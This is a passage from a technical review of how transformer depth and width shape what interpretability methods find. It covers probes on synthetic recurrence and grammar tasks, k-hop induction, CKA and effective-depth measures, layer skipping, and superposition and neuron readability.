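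These results come from one trained model per row and one split of the probe's data. The MLP probes had at least 2,048 inputs but only 2,000 training examples, so they could have fitted noise and missed a weak signal. But the attention probes, which had at most 512 inputs, also stayed at chance in every first layer. Chen and colleagues did not probe the residual stream, so the rule may be decodable there.

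The one-layer model of width 512 still predicts well under both rules. Chen and colleagues gave it six random values followed by two that obeyed one of the rules. It predicted the ninth value correctly in 99.5% of cases under the first rule and in all cases under the second.

One way to do this would be to avoid identifying the rule at all. Every sequence that follows either rule also satisfies a single longer formula:

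q_t = 3q_{t−1} + 2q_{t−2} − 5q_{t−3} − 3q_{t−4} (mod 127)

For instance, the first rule gives 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, and the formula gives the fifth value as 9 + 4 − 5 − 3 = 5. The second rule gives 1, 1, 5, 13, 41, and the formula gives the fifth value as 39 + 10 − 5 − 3 = 41. A model that used the formula would need the last four values but not the rule that produced them.

Another of Chen and colleagues' tests counts against this. They tried all 127 possible fifth values while keeping the sixth, seventh and eighth fixed. The longer formula would give the right ninth value for only one of the 127, but the one-layer model was right more than 95% of the time. Its predictions therefore do depend on which rule the last three values follow. Chen and colleagues leave the mechanism open, but perhaps the model's MLP maps combinations of values directly to answers, without any direction that represents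 the rule separately.

They also prove that a two-layer transformer can solve the task by checking each candidate rule in the first layer and combining the checks in the second. If the trained models worked this way, a probe on the first layer's MLP should have identified which rule passed. It didn't, so the trained models probably use a different method.

### Variables a model can skip

Masked values give a model a clearer opportunity to skip a variable. Under the earlier rule "add the last two", if q8 is masked, the model can either calculate q8 first or compute q9 directly as 2q7 + q6.

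On a valid sequence both methods give the same answer, so accuracy can't distinguish them. Chen and colleagues therefore gave a two-layer model random values instead and solved for the coefficients that best explained its predictions. For each of three patterns of missing values, they recovered a formula other than "add the last two", and these formulas matched 90.0% to 98.8% of the model's predictions.

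Increasing the width of two-layer models from 1,024 to as much as 4,096 let them handle longer gaps, of up to eight missing values. Different patterns of missing values need different formulas, which would explain why the extra width helped. Adding layers at a width of 1,024 had a similar effect. Extra layers could let a model fill in the missing values one at a time, but Chen and colleagues did not show that their deeper models did this.

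If a probe recovered the missing value q8 from a deep model but not from a wide one, that would not necessarily mean the deep model is more interpretable. The wide model might compute its output without q8, and its formula could be just as easy to write down. This is an inference, because Chen and colleagues probed only for the rule, not for missing values. A test would train both shapes on masked sequences, probe each for q8, and recover the formula each one uses.

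Width can't always replace depth. When sequences had both missing values and an unstated rule, a model with six layers of width 1,024 learned the task, but one with two layers of width 4,096 did not, despite having more than five times as many weights in its layers. With four unstated rules and no missing values, neither 12 layers nor a width of 4,096 was enough. Introducing the rules one at a time during training let a four-layer model learn ten rules.

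A model's shape limits which methods it can use, but the training objective and the order of the data also affect which method it learns, and therefore which variables it computes. Some rules that use the last three values have an equivalent formula with only two terms. For example, q_t = q_{t−1} + q_{t−2} + q_{t−3} implies q_t = 2q_{t−1} − q_{t−4}. Under the usual training objective, a two-layer model switched to such a shortcut as soon as enough values were available. When Chen and colleagues gave errors on the first prediction 40 times as much weight, a model of the same shape used the original rule throughout.

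### The hidden structure of sentences

*Stagewise and Interpretable Emergence of Inside—Outside Computation in Transformer-based Language Models* (Parley, 2026) studied hidden variables more like those in language. In an artificial grammar, a symbol at the top of a tree expands into two or three symbols, each of which expands in the same way. Three rounds of expansion produce a sentence of 8 to 27 tokens. The model reads every token except the last and predicts the last.

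Because the number of branches varies, three neighbouring tokens may form one group or be split between two. The inside-outside algorithm gives the best possible predictions by making two passes over the tree. The inside pass works up from the tokens, calculating how likely each symbol is to have produced each stretch of the sentence. The outside pass then works back down, using the rest of the sentence to discard groupings that don't fit.

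Parley probed for three hidden symbols, two covering three tokens each and one covering nine. They became decodable one after another during training, as the loss fell from one plateau to the next. Early in training, only the first few layers affected the prediction. By the end, the nine-token symbol was decodable from about the middle layer onwards, and the second half of the model gradually improved its prediction of the last token.

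This was true of both a model with 6 layers of width 512 and one with 12 layers of width 256. The symbol therefore appeared at a similar relative depth in both, as the board did in chess, even though the deeper model had half as many weights across its layers.

With a simpler grammar, in which every symbol had exactly three branches, a three-layer model needed only one layer for each level of the tree. A probe on the first layer's output could predict the last token as well as is possible using only the lowest level of rules. The second and third layers each added another level. So the order in which variables appear depends on the task, and two models can have different layer-by-layer curves because of their data rather than their shape.

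Parley also compared two models of nearly equal size, one with three layers of width 768 and one with six layers of width 512. The three-layer model has about 12% more weights in its layers. On sentences with varying branches, the six-layer model reached the best possible loss, but the three-layer model never did, even after about 10 million training steps and a search over learning rates and weight decay. Parley conjectures that the task needs at least four layers, and found almost no further benefit from increasing the number of layers from six to twelve.

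So size could not make up for a lack of depth on this task. However, Parley did not report probes of the three-layer model here. The model may have failed to compute the nine-token symbol or computed it too late to use it.

### How many layers a chain of steps needs

A transformer can sometimes use far fewer than k layers to do a task that requires k steps in order. *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* shows this with a task called k-hop induction. In the sequence "b a e b c a b e b d e a", the first hop starts at the final "a", goes back to the previous "a", and moves to the letter after it, "b". The second hop goes from that "b" back to the previous "b" and moves to the letter after it, "c".

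A transformer can find the one-hop destination of every token at the same time. In the next layer, each token can look up its destination's destination, which is two hops away. Each further layer doubles the number of hops, to four, then eight. The paper proves that ⌊log₂ k⌋ + 2 layers are enough for k hops (the brackets mean rounding down), even with a single head per layer and a width that doesn't grow with k. Six layers are therefore enough for sixteen hops. If the earlier conjecture about graph cycles holds, the number of layers must grow at least in proportion to log k, unless the width multiplied by the number of heads grows almost as fast as k.

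Trained models followed the formula closely. At a width of 128, three layers could handle two hops, four layers could handle four, five could handle eight and six could handle sixteen. The attention patterns also showed many of the expected intermediate steps. For one sixteen-hop input, heads in layers 2 to 6 of the six-layer model attended 1, 1, 2, 3 and 8 hops back, which is similar but not identical to the 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 in the proof's construction.

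A four-layer model got 61% of tokens wrong on the sixteen-hop task. One second-layer head made a single hop, but no head in a later layer clearly matched a longer one. On the four-hop task, which the model could solve, it had heads that attended two hops back. This is good evidence that depth affects which intermediate variables a model computes, although it comes from attention patterns rather than probes or interventions.

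Extra size does not explain the benefit of depth here either. Doubling the width and the number of heads helped about as much as adding one layer, so a two-layer model of width 256 should perform roughly like a three-layer model of width 128. But the two-layer model has 1.61 million parameters, more than the 1.21 million in the six-layer model of width 128 that could handle sixteen hops.

The depth a model needs can also grow faster with the number of steps. Yao, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, trained models to answer questions that required two, three or four reasoning steps, without writing any of them down. The number of layers the models needed grew in proportion to the number of steps, and the amount of training data grew exponentially. One possible reason for the difference in depth is that a model that has to recall each fact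 from its weights may need to finish one lookup before starting the next. The doubling method works when every link in the chain is in the input, because all the tokens can follow their links in parallel. The study also covered a narrow range. For two, three and four steps, the logarithmic formula gives three, three and four layers, which would be hard to tell apart from slow linear growth.

Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, found that depth helped even when models wrote out their reasoning. They generated school-style maths problems in which each quantity depends on others, such as the number of backpacks in each classroom. A 16-layer model of width 576 solved longer problems than a 4-layer model of width 1,920 that was twice as large. Before writing its first step, a model must work out which quantities the answer depends on. In deeper layers, probes could identify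 necessary quantities further from the question in the chain of dependencies, which suggests that the model traces the chain back layer by layer.

### Depth and size rise together

Most of these experiments add layers without making them narrower, so the deeper models are also larger. At the same width, an eight-layer Othello model has eight times as many weights in its layers as a one-layer model. The 16-layer chess model has twice as many parameters as the 8-layer one, and the board that probes decode from it may be more accurate just because the model is bigger and better. In the k-hop experiments, going from two to six layers at a width of 128 nearly tripled the model's total size.

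In a few comparisons, the deeper model did better despite being smaller, which makes it hard to attribute every benefit of depth to size. The comparisons include one pair of Chen and colleagues' rule models, Parley's models with three and six layers, and the maths models of Ye and colleagues. But they all involve artificial tasks with a known series of steps, and only Chen and colleagues' pair shows the same probe succeeding on one shape and failing on the other. *The Impact of Depth on Compositional Generalization in Transformer Language Models* (2023) compared models of equal size and different depth on ordinary language, at 41, 134 and 374 million parameters, but it measured their performance rather than what a probe could decode.

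An Othello experiment could fill part of this gap. Transformers with two layers of width 1,024, eight of width 512 and 32 of width 256 all have about 25.2 million weights in their layers. Probing all three, with several seeds each, would show whether the board can be recovered as accurately from two wide layers as from eight or 32 narrower ones. None of the Othello or chess studies made this comparison.

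## Whether extra layers do different work

A 32-layer transformer might use its extra layers for steps that an 8-layer model has too few layers to perform, or it might divide the same steps into smaller ones. Probe accuracy can rise from layer to layer in either case, so researchers also compare layers with one another and remove layers to see what changes.

### Comparing two layers

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) scores the similarity of two layers from 0 to 1. The experimenter runs the same inputs through both layers and subtracts the average from each dimension. For each layer, the experimenter then makes a table of the dot products between the vectors for every pair of inputs. CKA measures how closely the two tables match:

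CKA = (sum of K_ij × M_ij) / √[(sum of K_ij²) × (sum of M_ij²)]

Here K_ij and M_ij are the entries for inputs i and j in the first and second layers' tables. The two layers can have different widths, as with the feature kernels that Vyas and colleagues compared.

Suppose one layer represents four inputs as (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1), and another represents the same inputs as (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, −1) and (−1, 1). The layers agree on the first number, but their second numbers are uncorrelated. Centered kernel alignment (CKA) measures how similar the two layers are by comparing tables, one per layer, of the dot products between every pair of inputs, including each input with itself. The products of matching entries in the two tables add up to 16, and the squared entries in each table add up to 32, so CKA is 16/32, or 0.5.

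Multiplying the first number by three in both layers changes the sums to 1,296 and 1,312 and raises CKA to 0.99. The second numbers are still unrelated, and CKA would be 0 without the first, but the first now accounts for 90% of the variance. In real activations, the direction with the most variance is the first principal component. If it dominates, two layers can look nearly identical whatever else they contain.

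CKA ignores rotations and overall changes of scale. This makes sense when comparing separate models, because the residual stream has no natural axes. Within one model it can be misleading, because later layers read particular directions. If a layer only rotated the stream, later layers would receive different inputs, but the CKA between the stream before and after that layer would still be 1.

The score can also depend on width. For two layers of unrelated random values, CKA is about d/(n + d), where n is the number of inputs and d is the width. With 1,000 inputs, that gives 0.34 at width 512 and 0.11 at width 128. *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* (Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein, 2026) reports 0.093 for random values with 10,000 inputs and a width of 1,024, which matches the formula. An unbiased version of CKA removes this effect, so it is the better choice for comparing models of different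 shapes.

CKA doesn't measure whether a later layer could use the information in a representation. Stitching tests this by passing the output of one model's early layers through a trained linear map into another model's later layers. In *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity*, Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023) stitched together three-layer and four-layer transformers with two activation functions, GeLU and SoLU. Feeding GeLU representations into a SoLU model raised the loss less than feeding SoLU representations into a GeLU model. CKA gives the same score in both directions, so it can't detect this difference.

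### Blocks of similar layers in image networks

The founding study of how depth and width affect layer similarity used image classifiers, not transformers. Nguyen, Maithra Raghu and Simon Kornblith trained ResNets, whose layers add their outputs to a running total, as transformer layers do. For CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images, the deep networks had 32 to 164 layers at the standard width, and the wide ones had 14 to 38 layers at up to ten times that width. The researchers trained ten copies of each shape for the CKA comparisons.

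As the networks got deeper or wider, a long run of layers with very high CKA between them appeared, mostly in the later part of the network. Nguyen et al. call this a block structure. It appeared in every copy of the large networks they checked, although its size and position varied. When they cut the training data, narrower networks developed it too. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories instead of CIFAR-10's 10, it appeared only at greater depths. They therefore attribute the block structure to a network being large, through depth or width, relative to its task and data.

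A single principal component explained most of the variance inside the block, and each layer passed it on to the next. Removing this component from the activations nearly eliminated the block from the CKA scores, much as in the four-input example.

Two other tests also suggested that the similar layers in a block were redundant. The accuracy of linear probes for the image's category rose steadily from layer to layer in networks without a block, but barely improved inside the block in networks with one. Removing parts of the middle stage, while keeping the residual connections that carry the running total past them, reduced accuracy only slightly in networks with a block but more in those without. Even so, the layers inside the block applied nonlinear functions to their inputs rather than simply copying them.

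The block's contents differed between copies of the same network, but layers outside it were fairly similar. Wide and deep networks that had similar accuracy and no block also resembled each other, and their most similar layers were at about the same relative depth. If transformers behave the same way, a researcher who understands a network of one shape might be able to predict roughly where to find similar representations in a network of another shape, except inside a block.

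Networks with similar layers did not always behave identically, however. The study trained 100 copies of a 62-layer ResNet and 100 of a 14-layer one with twice the standard width. Their average accuracy on CIFAR-10 was statistically indistinguishable, but they tended to get different images wrong. The differences were much larger than those between two groups of 100 copies of the 62-layer network, so random variation between runs doesn't explain them. Assuming the standard design, the deep network has nearly 40% more weights, so the two networks are matched in accuracy but not in size.

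On the larger ImageNet dataset, wide and deep networks differed significantly on 419 of 1,000 categories, when chance would produce about 50. The differences were small, however. Wide networks had higher accuracy on buildings and geological formations (74.9% against 74.6%), and deep networks had higher accuracy on consumer goods (72.4% against 72.1%). Both got 81.6% on dogs. The categories explained only 11% of the variance in how the networks differed on individual images, so a rule such as "wide networks are better at scenes" explains little of the difference between them.

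### Similar middle layers in transformers

Brown, Godfrey and colleagues looked for the same pattern in Pythia, a family of language models trained on the same text. In the model with 6.9 billion parameters, the first three layers were similar to one another, as were the middle layers, while the last layer differed from the rest. Layers within a model were also more similar to one another in larger models, up to 1 billion parameters.

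However, the larger Pythia models are generally both deeper and wider, and they also have lower loss, which Brown and colleagues point out could explain the rise in similarity. The 2.8-billion-parameter model was an exception, with middle layers unlike those of the other large models. The paper suggests that the model's smaller attention heads, which have 80 dimensions compared with 128 or 256 in the others, may be responsible. If so, a comparison of shapes that lets head size vary could find differences between layers that have little to do with depth.

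Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, measured how far each layer turns a token's vector. In the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, the first and last layers turned it by nearly 90 degrees, while most middle layers turned it by small and similar amounts. This pattern held for 99.6% of tokens. Most of the rest seemed to be the first tokens of documents, whose vectors hardly changed in the middle layers. Across Pythia models, the average turn per middle layer was roughly inversely proportional to the number of layers.

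The researchers considered three explanations for what extra layers do. Layers might build increasingly abstract features from earlier ones, move the representation along a smooth path in small steps, or act as an ensemble, in which many layers make similar corrections and their errors partly cancel. The researchers argue against the first because the representations of simple inputs did not stop changing early, and against the second because successive updates pointed in quite different directions. If L layers make independent errors of the same size, the squared error of their average is proportional to 1/L. In a fit to about 200 published training results, part of the loss fell as L to the power of −1.2, with an uncertainty of 0.3, which is consistent with the ensemble explanation.

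The argument that layers don't build features is weaker than the measurements, because a layer could compute an important new feature along one direction while barely turning the whole vector. *Emergent Inverse-Depth Scaling From Nonlinearity In Attention* (2026) accepts the ensemble account and attributes the behaviour to the nonlinearity in attention. If this behaviour is general to transformers, many layers in a deep, narrow model should resemble one another even with good hyperparameters.

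### What the second half of a language model does

In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) argue that large language models spread the same kinds of computation over more layers. In Llama 3.1 70B, the size of each layer's update relative to the residual stream fell sharply around the middle of the model, then rose again in the last few layers.

They also skipped layers, passing a layer's input straight to the next one. Skipping a layer in the second half of the model for only the earlier tokens of a maths problem had little effect on how the model processed later tokens. When they skipped it for every token, the predictions changed about as much as when they skipped a layer in the first half. Late layers therefore matter for predicting the next token, but mostly do not produce results that later tokens use.

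The logit lens, which applies the unembedding matrix to the residual stream at an intermediate layer, gave a similar result. From about the middle of the model, its predictions quickly approached the final ones. Csordás and colleagues conclude that the second half mainly refines the current prediction. This may be inefficient, but the two halves still do different work, which is a form of specialisation.

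To test whether a deeper model does anything new, they trained linear maps from each layer of the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model to each layer of the 14-billion-parameter one. The models have 28 and 48 layers, so this took 1,344 maps. The maps generally predicted best between layers at the same relative depth, as with the image networks and the chess models, so the larger model looks like a stretched version of the smaller one.

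This comparison covers only one pair of models, and the larger one is wider as well as deeper. The error of a linear map depends mostly on the directions with the most variance. If the 14-billion-parameter model computed something new along a direction with 1% of the variance, the map could miss it completely and still predict 99% of the variance. The results therefore don't rule out new computation in the deeper model.

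Some of the paper's other results fit poorly with the idea of wasted layers. Qwen 3 32B seemed to use all of its layers, with the early ones working fairly independently until about layer 40, where it began combining information from different tokens. Across 132 language models, depth also predicted benchmark scores after controlling for width.

### How much depth counts as used?

*What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (Hu, Zhou and Zhang, 2025) uses some of these tests to locate three points in a model's depth. The first is the layer where updates switch from mostly opposing the existing stream to mostly reinforcing it. The second is where the logit lens prediction's difference from the final prediction falls below half its maximum, and the third is where its top five tokens begin to overlap substantially with the final top five. The table gives each point as a share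 of the model's layers, for base models on a test of everyday language understanding.

| Qwen 2.5 model | Layers | Updates begin reinforcing | Difference halves | Top five begin to match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 28 | 61% | 75% | 86% |
| 7 billion | 28 | 61% | 86% | 89% |
| 14 billion | 48 | 58% | 85% | 96% |
| 32 billion | 64 | 69% | 95% | 97% |

Hu and colleagues conclude that the share of effective layers stays about the same as models grow, so bigger models have more ineffective layers. The first measure roughly supports this. But by the last measure, the largest model's likely next tokens don't begin to settle until 97% of the way through, which is evidence against its late layers being idle. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the logit lens measures are somewhat unstable. For one 1.5-billion-parameter model, the point where the difference halves moved from layer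 20 to layer 1 when the test changed to school maths.

The models in the first two rows both have 28 layers but differ in width, so comparing them gives a rough test of width. Updates begin reinforcing the stream at the same point in both, while the logit lens points come somewhat later in the wider model. But the wider model also has almost five times as many parameters, so this comparison does not show what would happen at equal size.

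### Do harder problems use more layers?

If a model solves a problem in steps, a problem with more steps should need more layers. Csordás and colleagues tested this with questions that required several facts and with maths problems of different difficulty. For each one, they averaged the layer numbers, weighting each layer by how much it affected later tokens. This average did not rise with the number of facts or the difficulty. Hu and colleagues also found little change between everyday language, school maths and competition maths, even in models trained to write out long chains of reasoning.

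Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026), in *Do Transformers Use Their Depth Adaptively?*, got a different answer with a more controlled task. Their models read short stories in which each sentence gave one family relation, and had to complete a final sentence by combining them. For example, if Michael has a son, John, and John has a sister, Elizabeth, then Elizabeth is Michael's "daughter". Each story contained two to ten relations and no distracting details. Every answer was a single token, so the model had to find it in one forward pass.

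In several of the larger pretrained models, including Llama 3.1 8B, the right answer began to appear in the logit lens a few layers earlier for short stories than for long ones. Most smaller models showed little difference. To locate the information about one relation in a story, Curth and colleagues also changed that relation, then copied activations from the original story into the changed one, one layer and token at a time. In longer stories, this information generally began moving to other tokens at an earlier layer, so the models used more of their layers to combine information.

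Fine-tuning GPT-2 and Pythia models on the task made the pattern clearer. When training could change every weight, answers to longer stories appeared in later layers, especially in the bigger models. When training could make only limited changes to the attention weights, the logit lens showed no such difference, although the copying experiments still did. The fully fine-tuned models lost their general language ability and did worse on stories longer than those in their training data, while the others kept their language ability and handled the longer stories well.

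Curth and colleagues suggest that the earlier studies missed this because they defined difficulty more loosely and averaged over many tokens. Many tokens in the written solution to a hard maths problem may still be easy to predict. That explanation is plausible, but the evidence from pretrained models is still limited. The copying experiments used at most 30 stories per condition, and one of their patterns did not appear with more varied family relations. The fine-tuning results are stronger evidence, but only for the claim that models with the same shape can divide the work between layers differently after different training.

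### A low ratio does not mean unused layers

Gahtan and colleagues identified a more basic problem with saying that a model uses only a few of its layers. They defined effective depth from the average CKA between layers at each distance:

effective depth = L / [1 + 2 × sum of (1 − k/L) × ρ(k)]

Here ρ(k) is the average CKA between layers that are k apart, and the sum runs from k = 1 to L − 1. The effective depth is L if all the layers are unrelated and 1 if they are all identical.

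Now suppose every layer adds something new to the stream, always of the same size and uncorrelated with everything before it. No layer is redundant, but layer 32's output still contains everything in layer 16's, and the CKA between them is 16/32, or 0.5. In general, the CKA between layers i and j is i/j when i is the earlier layer. Putting this into the formula gives an effective depth of 2L/(L + 1), which is always below 2. With two layers, for instance, ρ(1) is 0.5 and the effective depth is 2/1.5, or 1.33.

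The table compares this reference value with measurements from four of the 16 language models in the study.

| Model | Layers | Effective depth | Reference value | Effective depth ÷ layers | Reference ÷ layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 6 | 1.23 | 1.71 | 20.5% | 28.6% |
| Pythia-160M | 12 | 1.34 | 1.85 | 11.2% | 15.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 1.47 | 1.94 | 4.6% | 6.1% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 64 | 1.34 | 1.97 | 2.1% | 3.1% |

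The ratio is ten times as high for the 6-layer model as for the 64-layer one, mostly because similar numbers are divided by 6 and by 64. It would therefore make a wide model seem to use its depth better than a deep one even if every layer in both did something new. Models with random weights also had ratios within 1.8 percentage points of those of the trained models, so the ratio depends more on the architecture than on what the model has learned.

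Fifteen of the 16 models fell below the reference value, by 21% to 44%. Gahtan and colleagues attribute this gap mainly to correlation between different layers' updates. A few tokens with very large vectors affected some scores, but all 16 models were below the reference after the researchers rescaled each token's vector or removed the first principal component. In Nguyen's image networks, by contrast, removing that component nearly eliminated the block.

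The correlated updates and Liu and colleagues' finding that successive updates point in quite different directions can both be true, because CKA ignores rotations. Two updates can be at right angles for every token and still group the inputs the same way. Gahtan and colleagues also averaged over all the tokens in a passage before comparing layers, which may hide differences between individual tokens.

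A higher effective depth isn't necessarily better. In a 12-layer model trained on Shakespeare, Gahtan and colleagues reduced how much of the stream each sublayer carried forward. Keeping 75% left the ratio at about 9%. Keeping only 25% made the layers most distinct, raising the ratio to 27%, but the model then did no better than guessing from the frequencies of letters and other characters.

### Similar layers can still be specialised

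A small update to a token's vector can change the model's prediction. Suppose the vector has length 20, and a layer adds a vector of length 1 at right angles to it. The cosine similarity between the vectors before and after is 0.999, so by that measure the layer changed almost nothing. But if later layers can detect whether the subject is plural only from the new direction, removing the layer could change "are" to "is".

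Yoo's token-by-token approximations, described earlier, offer some evidence that this happens in real models. They reproduced the main direction of most layer updates, but for many tokens the part they missed pointed more than 60 degrees away from that direction. Larger errors usually came with larger changes in the output, so Yoo concludes that functionally important computation is concentrated in the part the approximations missed. The correlation doesn't fully establish that, since larger errors would tend to change the output more wherever they occurred.

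Removing layers is a more direct test than measuring similarity, but it also has limits. If two layers can each do the same job, removing either one doesn't hurt performance, but removing both hurts it a lot. The ensemble account also implies that each layer can seem dispensable even though the model needs many of them. If part of the loss is proportional to 1/L, a model trained with 31 layers has only 3% more of that loss than one with 32, but a model with 16 has twice as much.

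The effect of removing layers also depends on the test. Csordás and colleagues cite work by Gromov and others in which removing about half of a model's layers had little effect on its score on a broad multiple-choice exam but made it worse at maths. A researcher who used only the exam would have concluded that those layers were redundant.

A better test of specialisation would skip each layer in turn and record which predictions get worse. If skipping layer 10 mainly harms subject–verb agreement and skipping layer 11 mainly harms arithmetic, the layers do different work even if their CKA is 0.99. If skipping either one harms the same predictions by similar amounts, they may be interchangeable, and swapping them would test this further. According to Csordás and colleagues, earlier studies found that language models tolerate swaps between neighbouring layers fairly well, except near the beginning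 and end of the network. That tolerance is better evidence of overlapping roles than similarity scores alone.

### What applies to small models

A two-layer transformer has no middle layers, so it can't have a long run of similar ones. Some tests of late layers are also meaningless at that depth. One such test measures how much a layer affects the processing of later tokens. The final layer of any transformer has no such effect, because no attention follows it, so the test gives zero for that layer whatever it has learned. That layer is half of a two-layer model but only 1/32 of a 32-layer one.

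Late layers can be weak in small models too. *From Words to Amino Acids* (2026) studied models trained on protein sequences and found that skipping late layers had relatively little effect on later processing even at 35 million parameters, and that this pattern became stronger with size. Models that do not predict the sequence strictly in order also had a group of early layers with little effect, so the training objective may influence where redundancy appears.

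If the image results carry over, a small model trained on a very small dataset may also be more likely to develop a long run of similar layers. Many synthetic tasks can generate unlimited examples, which would reduce that risk. But an experimenter who reuses the same few thousand examples could get redundant layers that have little to do with the model's shape.

Small models trained on a task with clear steps may use their layers more fully than large general-purpose ones. Csordás and colleagues trained transformers with 244 million parameters from scratch on arithmetic problems and found that later steps of a calculation used later layers. The effect was stronger when the models learned to predict only the answers, not the questions, and stronger still in a design that reuses the same weights at different depths. When they fine-tuned a pretrained Llama model with 3 billion parameters on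 arithmetic, its use of depth barely changed on most examples. They based these findings on inspecting a few examples, but the results agree with the k-hop experiments, where heads in successive layers followed longer and longer chains.

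## Width and the readability of single neurons and features

The argument that extra width makes single neurons easier to read depends on how many features the wider model represents and which part of the model is wider.

### How features share dimensions

Elhage, Hume and colleagues studied superposition in a toy network that compresses a list of n features into d numbers and then tries to reconstruct the list. Each feature is zero in most inputs, and errors on some features cost more than errors on others. The reconstruction is

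x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Here x is the list of features, each column of W is one feature's direction in the d-dimensional space, b is a list of biases, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero.

With two dimensions for five features, the network represented more of the features when they were rarer. When every feature was always present, it gave the two most important ones perpendicular directions and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it represented four of them in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it represented all five, arranged as a pentagon.

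Two features stored as an opposite pair interfere less often when they are rare. Suppose feature A adds 1 to a dimension and feature B subtracts 1. If only A is present, the readout is 1 for A and −1 for B. ReLU turns the −1 into 0, so both readouts are correct. If both features are present, they cancel, and both readouts are 0 instead of 1. When each feature is present in 5% of inputs, independently of the other, both are present in only 0.25% of inputs.

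With more dimensions, a network can fit in many more directions that are nearly perpendicular. The overlap between two directions is the size of the dot product of their unit vectors. The Welch bound says how small the largest overlap among n unit vectors in d dimensions can possibly be:

√((n − d) / (d(n − 1)))

The bound follows from an n-by-n table of the dot products between all the vectors. The diagonal entries are all 1, so the table's eigenvalues add up to n, and at most d of them are non-zero. The squared eigenvalues therefore add up to at least n²/d, and the squared entries have the same sum. Subtracting the n that comes from the diagonal and dividing by the n(n − 1) other entries gives a mean squared overlap of at least (n − d)/(d(n − 1)). The largest overlap is at least the square root of that mean.

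For 10,000 features, the bound is about 0.088 at width 128, 0.062 at width 256 and 0.043 at width 512, so doubling the width divides the bound by roughly √2. These values are best cases. Among 10,000 random directions, the typical overlap is about as large as the bound, but the largest overlap is around 0.34 at width 256 and 0.25 at width 512.

### Extra room may hold extra features

If k other features are active with a strength of 1, and their overlaps with a given feature have random signs, the interference in that feature's readout is typically about √(k/d), where d is the model's width. With 20 other features active, that is 0.28 at width 256 and 0.20 at width 512.

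However, a wider model may also learn more features and have more of them active at once. If the model of width 512 represents 20,000 features instead of 10,000 and has 40 active at a time instead of 20, the interference is back to 0.28. This increase comes mostly from the number active at once, since doubling the total number of features raises the Welch bound only from 0.0430 to 0.0436. A wider model can therefore have less overlap between every pair of features and still be as hard to read as a narrower one.

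*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Yizhou Liu, Ziming Liu and Jeff Gore, 2025) used a similar toy model to study how superposition changes with width, d. When the network represented nearly all of its features, its loss fell roughly in proportion to 1/d, because the mean squared overlap between feature vectors fell at that rate. The paper also examined the vectors that real language models use to score each token in the vocabulary. Those vectors overlapped too, and their mean squared overlap also fell roughly as 1/d.

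This is good evidence that greater width separates a fixed set of features. It doesn't resolve the objection, because a model's vocabulary doesn't grow with its width, but the number of other features might. The wider language models were also generally deeper.

### Stream width and neuron count

The argument so far concerns the residual stream. The neurons are in the MLPs, and their number depends on depth as well as width. Among the models matched earlier at 6.29 million weights, the wide two-layer model has four times as many neurons per layer as the 32-layer model (2,048 against 512), but only a quarter as many in total.

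The number of neurons per layer and the total number of neurons lead to opposite predictions. If neurons serve several functions because each layer has too few of them, the wide model should have more readable neurons. If the model as a whole has too few, the deep model's neurons should be more readable, provided that its layers do different work. The deep model's neurons also read from a more crowded residual stream, so even a neuron with a single function might sometimes respond to the wrong input.

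*I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* (Linsefors, 2026) argues that trained transformers near full capacity compress features in the residual stream but not in the neurons, partly because superposition in both places would create too much interference and partly because the stream needs compression much more. It also cites a method for breaking a model's weights into components, which found fewer active components than neurons in the MLPs. If this is right, a wider stream might make features easier to decode without changing how many functions each neuron has.

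Neurons can also be hard to read even without superposition, as *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out, because a neuron can be polysemantic (respond to several unrelated things) for other reasons. Suppose a layer has two features and two neurons, and one neuron computes the sum of the features and the other their difference. The features have perpendicular directions, so nothing is in superposition, but both neurons respond to both features. Making the layer wider would not fix this unless training also lined the features up with the neurons.

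### Readable neurons in TinyStories

Eldan and Li found readable neurons in their model of width 64. Each fired on words with a common role, and one fired when a story introduced its main character. The two neurons they showed from GPT-2 XL had no obvious role, but the models differed in much more than size.

| | TinyStories model | GPT-2 XL |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | 8 | 48 |
| Width | 64 | 1,600 |
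| Weights in layers | 0.39 million | 1.47 billion |
| Neurons | 2,048 | 307,200 |
| Vocabulary | 10,000 tokens | About 50,000 tokens |
| Longest input | 512 tokens | 1,024 tokens |
| Training text | Synthetic stories for small children | General web pages |

The training text alone may well explain the difference, because simple stories contain fewer unrelated things for a neuron to respond to. The pairs of TinyStories models described earlier, which have equal non-embedding size, would be a much fairer test.

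Pearce, Dooms and Rigg (2024), in *Weight-based Decomposition*, come closer to addressing width directly. They trained one-layer transformers on the same stories, with an MLP whose neurons each multiply two weighted sums of the input. Without the usual nonlinear function, a researcher can calculate from the weights which input directions raise or lower a chosen output, such as the score for "swim". In a model of width 1,024, one such direction responded to stories about aquatic animals, and another to water in contexts without swimming, such as puddles and baths.

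Pearce and colleagues write that extra width "seems to improve both the accuracy and the interpretability" of these models. They base this on what they call superficial ablations and give no measurements. Widening a one-layer model also makes it larger, so any improvement could come from size rather than width. The directions they examined were combinations of neurons, not single neurons.

In their experiments with handwritten digits, the input directions looked noisy without regularisation. Adding random noise between layers and using weight decay made them much cleaner without changing accuracy. Two models of the same shape and accuracy can therefore differ in readability because they were trained with different regularisation.

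The activation function also affects how readable neurons are. According to *Anthropic's SoLU (Softmax Linear Unit)*, switching to SoLU raised the share of neurons that a person could quickly explain from 35% to 60%, with little change in performance, but may have made some of the remaining features harder to find. A comparison of shapes should therefore use the same activation function in both models and check whether the features that the neurons don't explain have become harder to read.

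### Are neurons already readable?

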